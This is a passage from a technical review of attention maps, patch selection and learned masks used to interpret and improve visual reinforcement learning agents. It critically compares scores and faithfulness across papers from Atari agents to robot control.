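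*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) added a "region-sensitive" module to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Two convolutional layers with 1 by 1 filters produce two maps of 7 by 7 scores. A softmax or a sigmoid, depending on the game, turns the scores into weights. The sigmoid maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, so its weights need not sum to 1. The agent multiplies the feature grid by each map of weights and adds the two results.

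The paper reports gains over the researchers' own rerun of Rainbow in seven of eight games, including 555% in Space Invaders. That gain is so large largely because the rerun scored only 3,001 points. The published Rainbow agent scored 18,789, and the new agent's 19,670 is only five per cent higher. The gain in Beam Rider depends less on the choice of baseline. The new agent scored 26,722 points there, against 17,657 for the rerun and 16,850 for the published agent.

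Yang and colleagues avoid stretching the map by taking the highest-scoring cell in each map and computing the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels. The gradient is zero outside the cell's receptive field, so the highlight falls in the right area. But they mark every pixel with a nonzero gradient, so the highlight covers roughly the whole receptive field, and they acknowledge that this area is too large to pinpoint single objects. The gradient also measures how pixels affect the attention score, not how they affect the action.

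In Enduro, one attention map stayed on the player's car while the other usually covered cars ahead. After the agent had passed enough cars for the day, both maps moved to the flags that mark success, and the agent stopped driving. Shortly before the next race, the agent started to accelerate, and one map moved to the mountains and sky, which change colour at dawn. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent recognises dawn as a sign of coming reward. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of example frames, and they did not test the inference by repainting the sky.

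In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) put several attention designs into the same PPO agent and trained each design five times per game. Their own module computes one weight per cell with the SoftPlus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and has no upper limit. The weights don't sum to one, so strictly speaking they form a mask. To visualize the weights, the researchers draw each cell's receptive field as a square with brightness proportional to its weight and add up the overlapping squares. The resulting highlights are in the right place but very blurry. A second, dense version moves its filters one pixel at a time and has receptive fields of only 13 by 13 pixels, which gives much sharper maps.

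| Network in the PPO agent | Beam Rider | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 6,949 | 618 | 3,808 | 4,874 | 1,920 | 3,867 |
| Weighted sum, after Sorokin and colleagues | 701 | 601 | 2,182 | 3,111 | 1,453 | 2,096 |
| Region-sensitive module | 583 | 605 | 3,851 | 3,943 | 1,670 | 2,562 |
| SoftPlus module, 7 by 7 grid | 6,634 | 624 | 5,094 | 5,421 | 2,440 | 9,359 |
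| SoftPlus module, 84 by 84 grid | 866 | 532 | 2,114 | 4,977 | 1,368 | 1,549 |

The coarse SoftPlus module reduced the agent's scores only slightly, if at all. Its lead in Space Invaders is uncertain because the standard deviation there was 13,230 points. The region-sensitive module, which had improved Rainbow in Beam Rider, scored far below the plain network in that game under PPO. The version tested here used a softmax in every game, but Yang and colleagues had also used one in Beam Rider, so the module's benefit seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

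The agent in the second row passes on only a weighted sum, as Sorokin and colleagues' agent did, but it uses stacked frames and no LSTM. It nearly matched the plain network in Breakout, so losing position in the sum can't be the whole reason Sorokin and colleagues' agent scored only 11 in that game. In most of the other games, using the sum did lower the score.

The agent with sharp attention maps scored low, but the sharpness may not be the cause. Its dense grid is so large that fitting it in memory required summing over all positions after the attention step. When Nikulin and colleagues added the same summing to the coarse network, its scores dropped too, for instance from 6,634 to 3,356 in Beam Rider.

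Besides inspecting the maps visually, they compared them with eye-tracking recordings of people playing five of the games. One of their measures rescales each map to mean zero and standard deviation one, then averages its values at the points where people looked, so a random map would score about zero. The coarse SoftPlus maps scored 1.59 in Enduro but 0.51 in Breakout, while the dense ones scored 1.39 in Breakout and −0.23 in Space Invaders.

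No design was best overall. Nikulin and colleagues write that all the models did better than random, but their numbers include several exceptions, including the −0.23. Agreement with human gaze is also different from faithfulness. A program may play well using cues that people never look at, and an accurate map of its policy would then agree poorly with the eye-tracking data.

Pham and Cangelosi's extractor addresses the location problem in its first convolutions. Their stride equals their filter width, so they don't overlap, and each feature cell depends on its own separate square of the image. Two small layers give each cell a score, a single softmax over all cells turns the scores into one map, and the agent multiplies the features by this map. The extractor then applies ordinary overlapping convolutions, because non-overlapping filters alone learn less efficiently.

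On 57 Atari games after 50 million frames, the full design had a mean human-normalised score of 944% and a median of 157%. The same agent without attention scored 922% and 140%, and one with only the non-overlapping part scored 896% and 134%. (The paper's table swaps the mean and median labels, almost certainly by mistake.) The sharper maps thus did not visibly lower the score.

The maps look crisp and line up with the objects, apart from short trails behind moving ones, which appear because the input stacks four frames. Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps only by eye, and call them clear and accurate in all 57 games. Their design makes the position of each weight exact, but it doesn't show how the later layers use the weighted features, and those layers still receive the full grid.

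Self-attention inside the convolutional network makes drawing a map harder still. Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, inserted it after the first layer of a PPO agent, where a grid of 400 cells produces 160,000 attention weights. Their main variant beat the plain agent in five of ten games, scoring 315,727 points against 222,650 in Demon Attack but 1,481 against 2,503 in Frostbite. This variant adds the attention output to the original features, so information can also bypass the attention layer. Manchin and colleagues made their pictures from gradients of the chosen action's score instead of the attention weights, a method that works equally well on an agent without attention.

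### Separate maps for the policy and the value estimate

Most of these agents use the same weights for the policy and the value estimate, so their maps mix the two. For example, the game score often had high weight in the maps of Mott and colleagues, who link this to its use in estimating value. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) separates the two in an agent called Mask-Attention A3C, which builds on A3C, an actor-critic method that trains many copies of the agent in parallel. After a shared convolutional network and convolutional LSTM, the agent splits into a policy branch and a value branch. Each branch computes its own sigmoid mask and multiplies its features by it.

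In four of six games, the scores with both masks were close to those of plain A3C. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose from 4,573 to 5,314. In Seaquest, it rose from 2,728 to 6,702 because only the agent with both masks learned to surface for oxygen. These scores come from the best of five training runs for each design, so they may reflect lucky runs more than typical ones.

To test the maps, Itaya and colleagues inverted the policy mask of the trained agent, replacing each value M with 1 − M. The agent's average score fell from 640 to 1.8 in Breakout, where random play gets 1.2, and by more than 90 per cent in every other game. They conclude that the highlighted regions are useful for choosing good actions.

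Inverting the mask weakens the highlighted features, but it also strengthens features that the later layers have only received at low strength. A network might well fail on such unfamiliar input even if the highlighted regions were unimportant, so the collapse is weaker evidence of their importance than it looks. Weakening only the highlighted cells, and in a separate run only the others, would have separated the two effects. Mott and colleagues' cutoff test comes closer to this, because it removes the low weights and strengthens the rest only slightly.

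In a second experiment, Itaya and colleagues changed the image itself, pasting a full oxygen gauge into Seaquest while the submarine was low on oxygen. The submarine kept rising for two frames and then went down again. The policy mask stopped covering the gauge immediately, whereas the value mask covered the whole gauge only two frames later. The pasted gauge clearly influenced the agent's actions, and the two masks responded differently to it, which a single shared mask could not have shown. As with the pasted fish of Mott and colleagues, this is one sequence from one game.

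### Soft attention in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from Atari to robots and other kinds of input. Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, studied simulated robot arms that push, lift and place objects. Their agent predicts five numbers that set the centre, width and tilt of a two-dimensional Gaussian, instead of a free weight for each cell. It then multiplies each cell's features by the Gaussian's height at that cell. In all six tasks, this method with PPO reached a 50% success rate in fewer steps than free weights did. In one task, pushing a T-shaped block, free weights did worse than no attention.

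The method can also train the attention with a second signal. The agent stores features from earlier frames together with the return that followed. For a stored frame a, it looks for two similar frames, one with a higher return (+) and one with a lower return (−), and adds the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\; D(z_a, z_+) - D(z_a, z_-) + \alpha\bigr).$$

Here z is a frame's features after weighting, D is the distance between two frames' weighted features, and α is a margin. The loss is zero when the weighted features of a are closer to the better frame's than to the worse frame's by at least α. If two scenes look alike but turn out differently, the loss pushes the attention towards whatever distinguishes them. It adjusts only the attention and leaves the convolutional network unchanged.

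In the T-block task, the agent then needed 1.87 times fewer steps than the plain agent to reach 50% success. Each step took longer to compute, but the total time fell by a fifth. With distracting objects on the table, the Gaussian without the extra loss did worse than no attention in this task, and adding the loss offset the drop. The method needs returns that vary, so it has little signal to use when nearly every attempt earns the same reward.

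Lee and colleagues show that unconstrained attention weights scatter over several regions, while Gaussian attention stays on one. A single Gaussian can only cover one region, so its tidier attention map doesn't show that the policy is more focused. They acknowledge that this limits their design, since a robot with two arms may need to attend to two distant places at once.

*FLEET* (2026) applies attention to event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. Its network has learned vectors that each gather information from the events through their own attention weights. Over an episode of a driving game, one vector's summed weights formed two lines beside the car, and another's spread over the distant part of the view.

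Researchers also use attention to study what reinforcement learning changes in large models. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained agents built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. During training, the language layers gave more attention to the image, while the information recoverable from the image-processing part stayed about the same. They conclude that better use of visual information is a key reason for the agents' improvement. They measured the total attention weight on the image, which does not show which part of the image the agent came to rely on.

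The Atari scores of 2015 to 2019 no longer matter much as measures of performance, but the agent of Mott and colleagues has remained the standard comparison for maps of this kind. Echchahed and Castro credit it with better generalisation and adaptability to unseen game configurations, which is generous given that the evidence is five wins in seven games and one test with a pasted fish. Pham and Cangelosi treated it as the state of the art in 2025, but they did not retrain it, because its code was not public and training it takes a lot of computing. They compared their agent with the earlier agent's published 2019 scores for six games and the old videos of its maps, and did not repeat the cutoff or blurring tests on either agent.

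## Selecting a fixed number of image patches

Soft attention lets through some information from every part of the frame, whereas the agent that Tang and colleagues built discards most of the frame. It cuts each image into 529 patches, keeps the ten with the highest scores, and passes only their positions, not their pixels, to the part of the network that chooses the action. The discarded patches can still affect the action because the agent scores all 529 to find those ten, so highlighting the ten may not show everything the policy uses.

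### How the patches vote

The agent first shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 colour pixels. It then moves a 7 by 7 window over the image, four pixels at a time, which gives 23 positions in each direction and 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches. Each patch is a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. Two small learned layers turn this list into a query q and a key k with four numbers each. The attention weights A and the scores s are

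$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{147})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{147})},\qquad s_j=\sum_i A_{ij}.$$

Each row of A sums to one. Tang and colleagues describe row i as patch i dividing one vote among all the patches, including itself, so s_j is the total vote for patch j. Ordinary self-attention would use the weights to average value vectors, but this agent has no value vectors and uses the weights only to rank the patches.

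Here is a vote among three patches:

| | For A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Vote of B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Vote of C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

If the agent keeps one patch, it keeps B, even though A and B both give most of their vote to A. Without C's vote, A's total would be 1.1 and B's would be 0.7. The agent discards C, which has the lowest total, but C's vote changes the selected patch from A to B.

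The real agent sorts the 529 totals and looks up the centre coordinates of the top ten patches. It feeds these 20 numbers, in order of rank, to an LSTM with 16 units, which outputs the action. It could also give the LSTM a colour histogram or convolutional features of each patch, but Tang and colleagues chose positions for simplicity.

The scoring step uses only the content of the patches, so identical patches get the same number of votes wherever they are. The controller then uses only the patches' positions. In CarRacing, the patches with the most votes contain the red and white markers at bends, and in Take Cover they contain fireballs. Patches with almost no votes are mostly featureless.

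### Training without gradients

Gradients can't pass through the choice of the top K patches, as explained earlier. In the example, A's total could rise from 1.3 to 1.35 and the agent would still keep B. If the agent multiplied the contents of the chosen patches by their scores, it would have some gradient to learn from. But this agent uses only the patches' coordinates, which are constants, so no gradient reaches the scoring layers.

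Tang and colleagues trained the agent with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only a score for each candidate agent. It maintains a normal distribution over all the agent's parameters. In each round it draws 256 candidates from the distribution, and each plays 16 episodes of CarRacing or five of Take Cover. CMA-ES then ranks the candidates by average score, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones, and widens the distribution in the directions that led to improvement.

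The widening requires a covariance for every pair of parameters. The agent has 3,667 parameters, 1,184 in the scoring layers and 2,483 in the controller, which makes about 6.7 million covariances to store. The world-model agent, with 4.7 million parameters, would need about 11 trillion, so the method depends on the agent being very small. Training also takes many episodes. Each round on CarRacing uses 4,096, and the agent reached the required score within 1,000 rounds, or about four million episodes.

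### Scores on the original and altered games

The trained agent averaged 914 in CarRacing and 1,125 in Take Cover, enough to solve both. The published world-model agent had already scored 906 and 1,092, so the gain on the ordinary games is negligible. The two agents differ far more when the picture changes. Tang and colleagues tested both on altered games without retraining them, using their own rerun of the world-model agent:

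| Game | Patch-selecting agent | World-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 |
| Road and grass colours shifted | 866 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 |
| Red blob | 898 | 446 |
| Take Cover, original | 1,125 | 959 |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 |
| Different floor texture | 1,120 | 218 |
| Blue blob with text | 1,035 | 240 |

The agent's design explains much of this. A red blob can affect the controller only by changing which patches are selected, whereas a world model that compresses the whole frame has to encode the blob.

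The agent still did worse after some of the changes. With shifted colours, its average fell below the 900 needed to solve CarRacing, and the standard deviation rose from 15 to 112, so some episodes must have gone badly. Scores in Take Cover vary so much that an average over 100 episodes is uncertain by about 60 points, so the drops for the new floor and the text could be chance, but the drop of 191 points for higher walls probably isn't. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these alterations suit attention-based methods. They did not change the appearance of the fireballs or other objects of interest, and they expect that doing so might make their agent perform as badly as the others, or worse.

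### A second lane, a cat and a field of noise

The agent did badly in three other tests. In one, Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, and the agent crossed over and drove on it. In another, they replaced the grass with a video, and the car stopped while the selected patches were on a cat with a white belly. The scoring layers had learned what road markings look like in an otherwise plain scene, but training never required them to distinguish markings from other eye-catching patches.

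The third test replaced the background with random noise. The agent trained on the normal game scored −58. Tang and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch in the noisy game. These agents selected only noise, never the road, but still scored 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty.

These agents found their way around a randomly generated track even though none of the patches they selected showed any of it. They may have located the road by elimination. The noise covers only the background, so a noisy patch marks a place where there is no road. Twenty such places outline the road better than five, which fits the rise in the scores. The votes of road patches may also have carried information about the road. Those patches are not selected, but their votes can affect which noisy patches are, just as C put B ahead of A.

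The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. One could test them by giving the controller the positions of randomly chosen noisy patches. If it drove as well as before, exclusion would be enough. A control agent with no visual input would also help, because the car always drives anticlockwise around a loop, and steering gently left may earn some points. Tang and colleagues report neither test. Still, a picture of this agent's ten patches would suggest that noise is important to it, although driving depends on where the road is.

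A milder version of the problem appears in Take Cover. The agent often selects patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses them as reference points for estimating its distance from the fireballs. This is doubtful because the panel never moves, so an LSTM can learn its coordinates as constants even if no patches there are selected.

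The panel patches' rank does change, and so does whether they make the top ten. The agent must always choose ten patches, even when only three are useful. When few fireballs are in view, panel patches may fill the remaining places, and more fireballs would push them out. A portrait patch among the ten could then indicate that few fireballs are near. This is also a guess, and blanking out the panel could test it.

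### When the selection encodes the answer

All 529 patches have access to the output, in the sense used earlier, because each can change the ranking. There are about 4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten patches from 529, and the agent in Take Cover has only three moves. The choice of patches can therefore carry more than enough information to hide the move in a code of the kind described earlier.

Selectors do learn such codes when nothing prevents it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* examined the method of Chen and colleagues on handwritten digits. The method trains a selector, which chooses pixels, together with a predictor, which classifies the digit from those pixels. The pair classified 96.0% of the digits correctly using a single pixel per image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit from the whole image and then picked a pixel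 to encode it.

The paper proves that such codes are the best solution to the training problem. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes (as with 784 pixels and ten digits), and that training penalises each selected feature. An optimal selector then needs at most one feature per example, because it can assign one feature to each class.

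A second proof covers features that determine which other features matter. The paper's example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, images of the heart predict survival when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may predict it better when troponin is normal. An optimal selector reads the troponin value, selects the right image and leaves troponin out. The predictor can infer the missing value from the kind of image it receives.

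The same could happen in Seaquest. A selector could use the oxygen gauge to choose between patches of the surface when oxygen is low and patches of fish when it isn't. The submarine's actions would then depend on the gauge, even if the gauge was never among the highlighted patches.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Tang and colleagues' agent. Its scoring layers are small and have no information about position, so they can't select the top left corner as a signal for "left" unless that corner looks distinctive. A larger selector with position information would not have this limitation.

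### Proposed remedies

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes REAL-X, a method that stops the predictor from learning the code by training it on random subsets of the features. The predictor learns to predict from the features themselves, so the selector has to find features that help it do so. EVAL-X uses the same kind of predictor to check other selectors. With EVAL-X's predictor, the single pixels that had given 96.0% accuracy gave 11.4%, about the same as guessing. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X's.

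On three artificial datasets with a controlling feature like troponin, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. Two radiologists ranked the image regions that four methods selected from chest X-rays, and they put REAL-X first almost every time.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, showed that REAL-X can still fail when it is allowed to select very little. They made images from four patches. The two patches on the right showed animals, and the colour on the left determined which animal was the label. A full explanation needs both the colour and that animal. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected the animal that was the label and left out the colour for every image in the dataset.

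Their definition of encoding amounts to the leakage test described earlier, written as an equation. Let x_v = a mean that the features in subset v have the values a, and let E_v = 1 mean that the selector chose v. The selection encodes information about the label y if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a).$$

If the two sides are always equal, then in the paper's phrase, "what you see is what you get".

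Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. But a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable, and a selection that encodes may then score higher than one that doesn't. In the animal images, the encoding selection, which left out the colour, scored −0.41, while one that always chose the same patch scored −0.61, where higher is better. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of patches. This lowers the first score to −0.87 and leaves the second at −0.61, which reverses the order. The penalty depends on estimates from additional trained networks, so errors in those networks can distort it.

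If the label is replaced with the action, the definition fits Tang and colleagues' agent almost by design, because the controller receives the selection but no pixel values. This may matter little in ordinary CarRacing, where a viewer can work out where the road goes from ten patches of road edge. With the status panel, the selected patches may not help a viewer in this way.

All these remedies come from classification, where the label is fixed in advance. An agent's actions determine which frames it sees next, so a controller trained on random patches would drive badly and see different scenes. One could avoid this by recording frames and actions from the trained agent, then training an EVAL-X model to predict the action from random subsets of patches.

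An explanation computed after training can leak the label in a similar way. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that if a method computes its scores for the true label, a fraction of the features can predict that label better than all of them.

### Training hard selection with gradients

Besides evolution, another way around the sorting problem is to draw the patches at random and train the probabilities with a policy gradient, which makes a draw more likely if it led to more reward than usual. Xu and colleagues' REINFORCE method does this, and *Language-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Hard Attention in Few-Shot Learning* (2023) does it for image classification. It treats the choice of regions as a game of several steps, starts from randomly placed patches and trains the selector with PPO. The reward comes partly from a classifier and partly from a vision-language model that describes the selected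 regions. Policy-gradient estimates are correct on average but noisy, because it is hard to tell from a single reward which of the chosen patches led to it.

The Gumbel-softmax, also called the Concrete distribution, replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation. For inputs with selection probabilities p, it computes

$$c_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

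where each u is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise g makes input i come out largest with probability p_i. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a hard choice. Leaving out the noise, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay as they are at τ = 1, while at τ = 0.1 they become 0.999, 0.001 and practically zero. Gradients pass through the formula, but at low temperatures they are tiny for most draws and very large for a few. No weight is exactly zero either, so during training some information from every input gets through.

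A straight-through estimator makes a hard choice when the network computes its output, then computes gradients as if the choice had been smooth. The discarded inputs are absent from the output, but the gradient comes from a slightly different calculation and can point in the wrong direction.

None of these techniques prevents encoding. *Have We Learned to Explain?* found encoding in both a method trained with the Concrete distribution and one trained with sampled gradients. It occurred because the selector and predictor were trained together, regardless of the type of gradient.

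### Later agents that choose patches

*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), one of several variations on Tang and colleagues' design, puts a new attention layer in front of their policy network. The layer has 1,024 output channels that attend to 256 patches. At each step, only 10 to 20 different patches had the largest weight in at least one channel, although nothing limited the number. The other patches still contribute because the attention is soft.

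*Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world* (2022) varied the number of patches in simulated navigation. Agents that kept fewer patches scored higher in the environment they trained in but generalised less well to others. This contradicts the idea that keeping fewer patches makes an agent more robust. The evidence for that idea comes largely from Tang and colleagues' altered games, but they varied the number of patches, K, only in the noise test, where more patches were also better.

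*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents* (2022) used the survival game Crafter to compare attention over a fixed grid of patches with attention that could cover any set of pixels. The grid version usually focused on two to five patches and performed better. The paper suggests this may have been because the freer version first had to learn what an object is.

Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Unsupervised Salient Patch Selection for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, select patches without using reward. They train a network to fill in missing parts of game frames collected by a randomly acting agent. During play, this network reconstructs each 8 by 8 patch from its neighbours, and the reconstruction error is the patch's score. Moving fish and submarines score higher than static background because they are harder to predict. The agent selects patches from highest to lowest error until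 another patch would add little to the total, up to a maximum set for each game, so the number selected varies from frame to frame.

A transformer then processes the contents of the selected patches. After 100,000 steps of play, the agent compared as follows with a version of Rainbow tuned for short training, and with a variant of itself that received every patch:

| Game | Selected patches | All patches | Tuned Rainbow |
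|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 670 | 406 | 341 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 904 | 760 | 1,015 |
| Seaquest | 558 | 538 | 396 |
| Battle Zone | 11,980 | 10,628 | 10,602 |

Selecting patches scored higher than using all patches in every game, though the lead in Seaquest is small and the Frostbite score has a standard deviation of 732. Because the selector never trains on reward, it can't learn to pass information to the policy through its choice of patches, but that choice also doesn't account for what the task requires. Jiang and Weng attribute the weak result in Ms. Pac-Man to this, since their method treats the pellets and corridors as predictable background. In Battle Zone, the mountains move, and the agent selects irrelevant patches.

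*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) limits the information used to choose patches. Its agent builds on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. A small network uses the agent's memory of the previous step to compute a mask for an 8 by 8 grid of patches. The network doesn't receive the current frame, so the mask can't carry new information from the patches it suppresses. Training penalises large masks and rewards keeping whatever reveals the agent's last action, which in the running-cheetah task was mainly the legs.

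The agent averaged 490 over six control tasks with random photographs as backgrounds, while DreamerV3 averaged 397. On plain backgrounds, the agent averaged 708 against DreamerV3's 777 and scored 474 against 724 in Walker Run, although Islam and Huber say that it matches DreamerV3 in this setting.

Their mask is also soft. It is random during training, and afterwards the agent multiplies each patch by its selection probability, which is never exactly zero, so no patch is removed completely. The agent also passes the mask on as an extra image channel, so that later layers can distinguish a dark pixel from a dimmed one. Those layers could in principle divide the dimmed pixel by its mask value and recover the original. The same weakness arises in the next family of methods, which trains masks over single pixels or connections.

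### Choosing among segmented objects

Large pretrained segmentation models made it practical to select whole objects instead of square patches. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (2023) uses a model, trained on 11 million images, that outlines whatever object a user points to. Its method, SAM-G, starts with one reference image in which a person has marked the relevant objects. The system finds matching points in each new frame, outlines the objects and gives the agent an image with everything else masked out. Having a person make the selection rules out a learned code, but the mask then shows what that person considered relevant.

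*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) compares this with an earlier agent, FTD, which segments the frame automatically and learns an attention weight for each segment. FTD combines the weighted segments into a new image for the policy and requires the number of segments to be set for each task.

Their own agent represents each image with a variable number of object vectors. A detector receives a short list of words such as "robot", "cube" and "background" and proposes boxes, and a segmentation model outlines the object in each box. The agent averages the image features inside each outline into one vector, and a transformer computes the action from these vectors. In one task, where a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl, the number of vectors ranged from 5 to 21 within a single episode.

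Brown and Berseth also tested a version limited to five objects. It matched the version without this limit on a simple pushing task but did worse on harder ones. In the apple task, the two versions learned at the same pace for 600,000 steps, after which the limited one did worse. A fixed K can therefore exclude information the task needs. In Take Cover, it may also have forced the agent to select patches it had no use for.

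Across eight robot tasks with strongly altered colours, textures, lighting and camera angles, the unlimited agent's overall return was 88 per cent higher than that of SAM-G, the best of the earlier methods. It did worse than SAM-G in some cases, such as a cube-poking task with a confusing table colour, where it scored 0.20 and SAM-G scored 0.27.

The agent often completed its task even when the detector temporarily missed an important object. Brown and Berseth attribute this partly to the image features, which come from a transformer that has already mixed information from the whole frame. The vector for the table can therefore contain information about the missing cube. This helps the robot, but it also means that deleting an object's vector does not fully remove the object from the policy's input. Robot models that prune image tokens partway through the network have the same problem. To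 keep all information about the cube from the policy, one would have to remove the cube from the image before the transformer's first layer.

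## Masks and sparse attention trained with the policy

A mask can set a value for every pixel, whereas a patch-based selector can only keep or drop whole squares. A network can learn to compute the mask from each frame while the agent learns its task. Reading the mask as an importance score requires knowing what leads the network to hide a pixel, and this is where the methods differ most.

### One value per pixel, trained by the critic

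*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) puts a small network called the Masker in front of an actor-critic agent. The Masker has three convolutional layers and about 10,000 parameters, which add 0.2 per cent to the agent's size. It takes one colour frame at a time and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent multiplies each pixel by its number and passes the dimmed frames to the actor and critic.

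The Masker has no loss of its own. Training adjusts it to reduce the critic's error, so the reward is the only outside signal it gets. Leaving out some details of the underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), this error is

$$L_Q=\bigl(Q(s\odot M(s),a)-r-\gamma\,\bar Q(s'\odot M(s'),a')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here s is the image, M(s) is its mask, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next image and action. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.

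If the Masker hides a pixel needed to predict value, the critic's error rises and training makes the pixel visible again. The formula doesn't directly reward hiding unnecessary pixels, but altering the training images creates a reason to hide them. The agent blends stored frames half and half with random photographs and trains the critic to give each blend the same value as the original frame. Suppose a background pixel has a brightness of 0.4, and the corresponding pixels in two photographs have 0.2 and 0.8. The critic receives 0.3 with the first photograph and 0.6 with the second, a difference of 0.3 that is unrelated to the reward. Multiplying both by a mask value of 0.1 cuts the difference to 0.03.

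The experiments fit this account. Grooten and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies in front of a plain background. They then replaced both the background and the ground with videos, a test known as "video hard". The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Agent | Average of six tasks | Catching a ball in a cup | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, plain training images | 175 | 176 | 168 |
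| Mask, plain training images | 183 | 190 | 95 |
| No mask, blended images | 481 | 327 | 526 |
| Mask, blended images | 664 | 758 | 504 |

The mask added an average of 8 points on plain training images and 183 on blended ones. In "video easy", a milder test that keeps the ground and uses only ten videos, the agent averaged 863 with the mask and 845 without it.

They also trained a real robot arm to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen. With videos playing behind the dot, the masked agent earned 0.74 points per step near the end of an episode, compared with 0.47 without the mask. The masks in this experiment were faint and left much of the frame visible. Another way of altering the training images gave clearer masks but a slightly lower score, so a mask's clarity is not a reliable guide to its usefulness.

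A high mask value is weak evidence that a pixel matters, since it may only mean that hiding the pixel never reduced the critic's error. Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value without changing the best possible policy or its Q-values, and conclude that an agent can safely mask distractions. This is true of masking one pixel at a time, but not always of masking several together. If a ball covers two pixels and either is enough to locate it, each counts as a distraction, but hiding both hides the ball. The definition also refers to the best possible policy, so even a mask that covered every distraction would describe what matters for the task, not necessarily what the trained agent depends on.

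### The agent's own saliency map as a training target

A year earlier, *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) introduced SGQN, an agent that uses masks only during training and acts on the full image. To make a mask, it computes how strongly each pixel affects the Q-value, using a version of the gradient that drops negative contributions. It then sets the highest-scoring pixels to one and the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the share of pixels to keep, often 2 to 5 per cent.

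The mask M enters two extra losses:

$$L_C=\bigl[Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M(s,a),a)\bigr]^2,\qquad L_{SL}=\text{BCE}\bigl(D(f(\tau(s)),a),\,M(s,a)\bigr).$$

The consistency loss, L_C, trains the critic to give the same Q-value whether or not the low-scoring pixels are blacked out. For the second loss, L_SL, the agent alters the image (τ), runs it through the encoder f, and trains a small decoder D to predict the original image's mask. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. L_SL trains the encoder to pick out the same important pixels when the background changes.

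| Training | Plain background | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Adding the consistency loss to mask prediction makes no difference on the plain background but doubles the score on video hard. Bertoin and colleagues explain this as a virtuous circle, in which the consistency loss sharpens the maps and sharper maps make better targets. They acknowledge that this depends on the first maps being reasonably good. If an early map highlights scenery that happens to correlate with reward, the same losses would strengthen the agent's dependence on it.

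Of the losses described here, L_C comes closest to training for faithfulness, because it directly penalises any influence of the hidden pixels on the Q-value. Even with a low L_C, the mask may not be faithful. L_C applies to the critic's estimate, which can differ from what drives the action. The mask also depends on the whole image, so the outline of the visible pixels may itself carry information, like the codes that selectors learn in classification.

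The two papers report different results for SGQN. On the five tasks they share, Bertoin and colleagues report an average of 906 in video easy, while Grooten and colleagues got 741 when they ran it themselves. MaDi's average of 839 therefore beats SGQN only if one uses the scores from Grooten and colleagues. The two papers' averages for SVEA, the maskless agent on which MaDi builds, are much closer, at 836 and 820. Grooten and colleagues describe SGQN as sensitive to the share of pixels it keeps, which may explain the gap in its scores.

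### Replacing pixels with noise

MaDi's dimming is reversible, since a later layer can multiply a pixel dimmed to a tenth by ten. Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, avoid this by mixing each pixel with random noise ε, in a method called InfoGating:

$$x^{ig}=m(x)\odot x+(1-m(x))\odot\varepsilon,\qquad L=L_{\text{task}}(x^{ig})+\lambda\,\lVert m(x)\rVert_1 .$$

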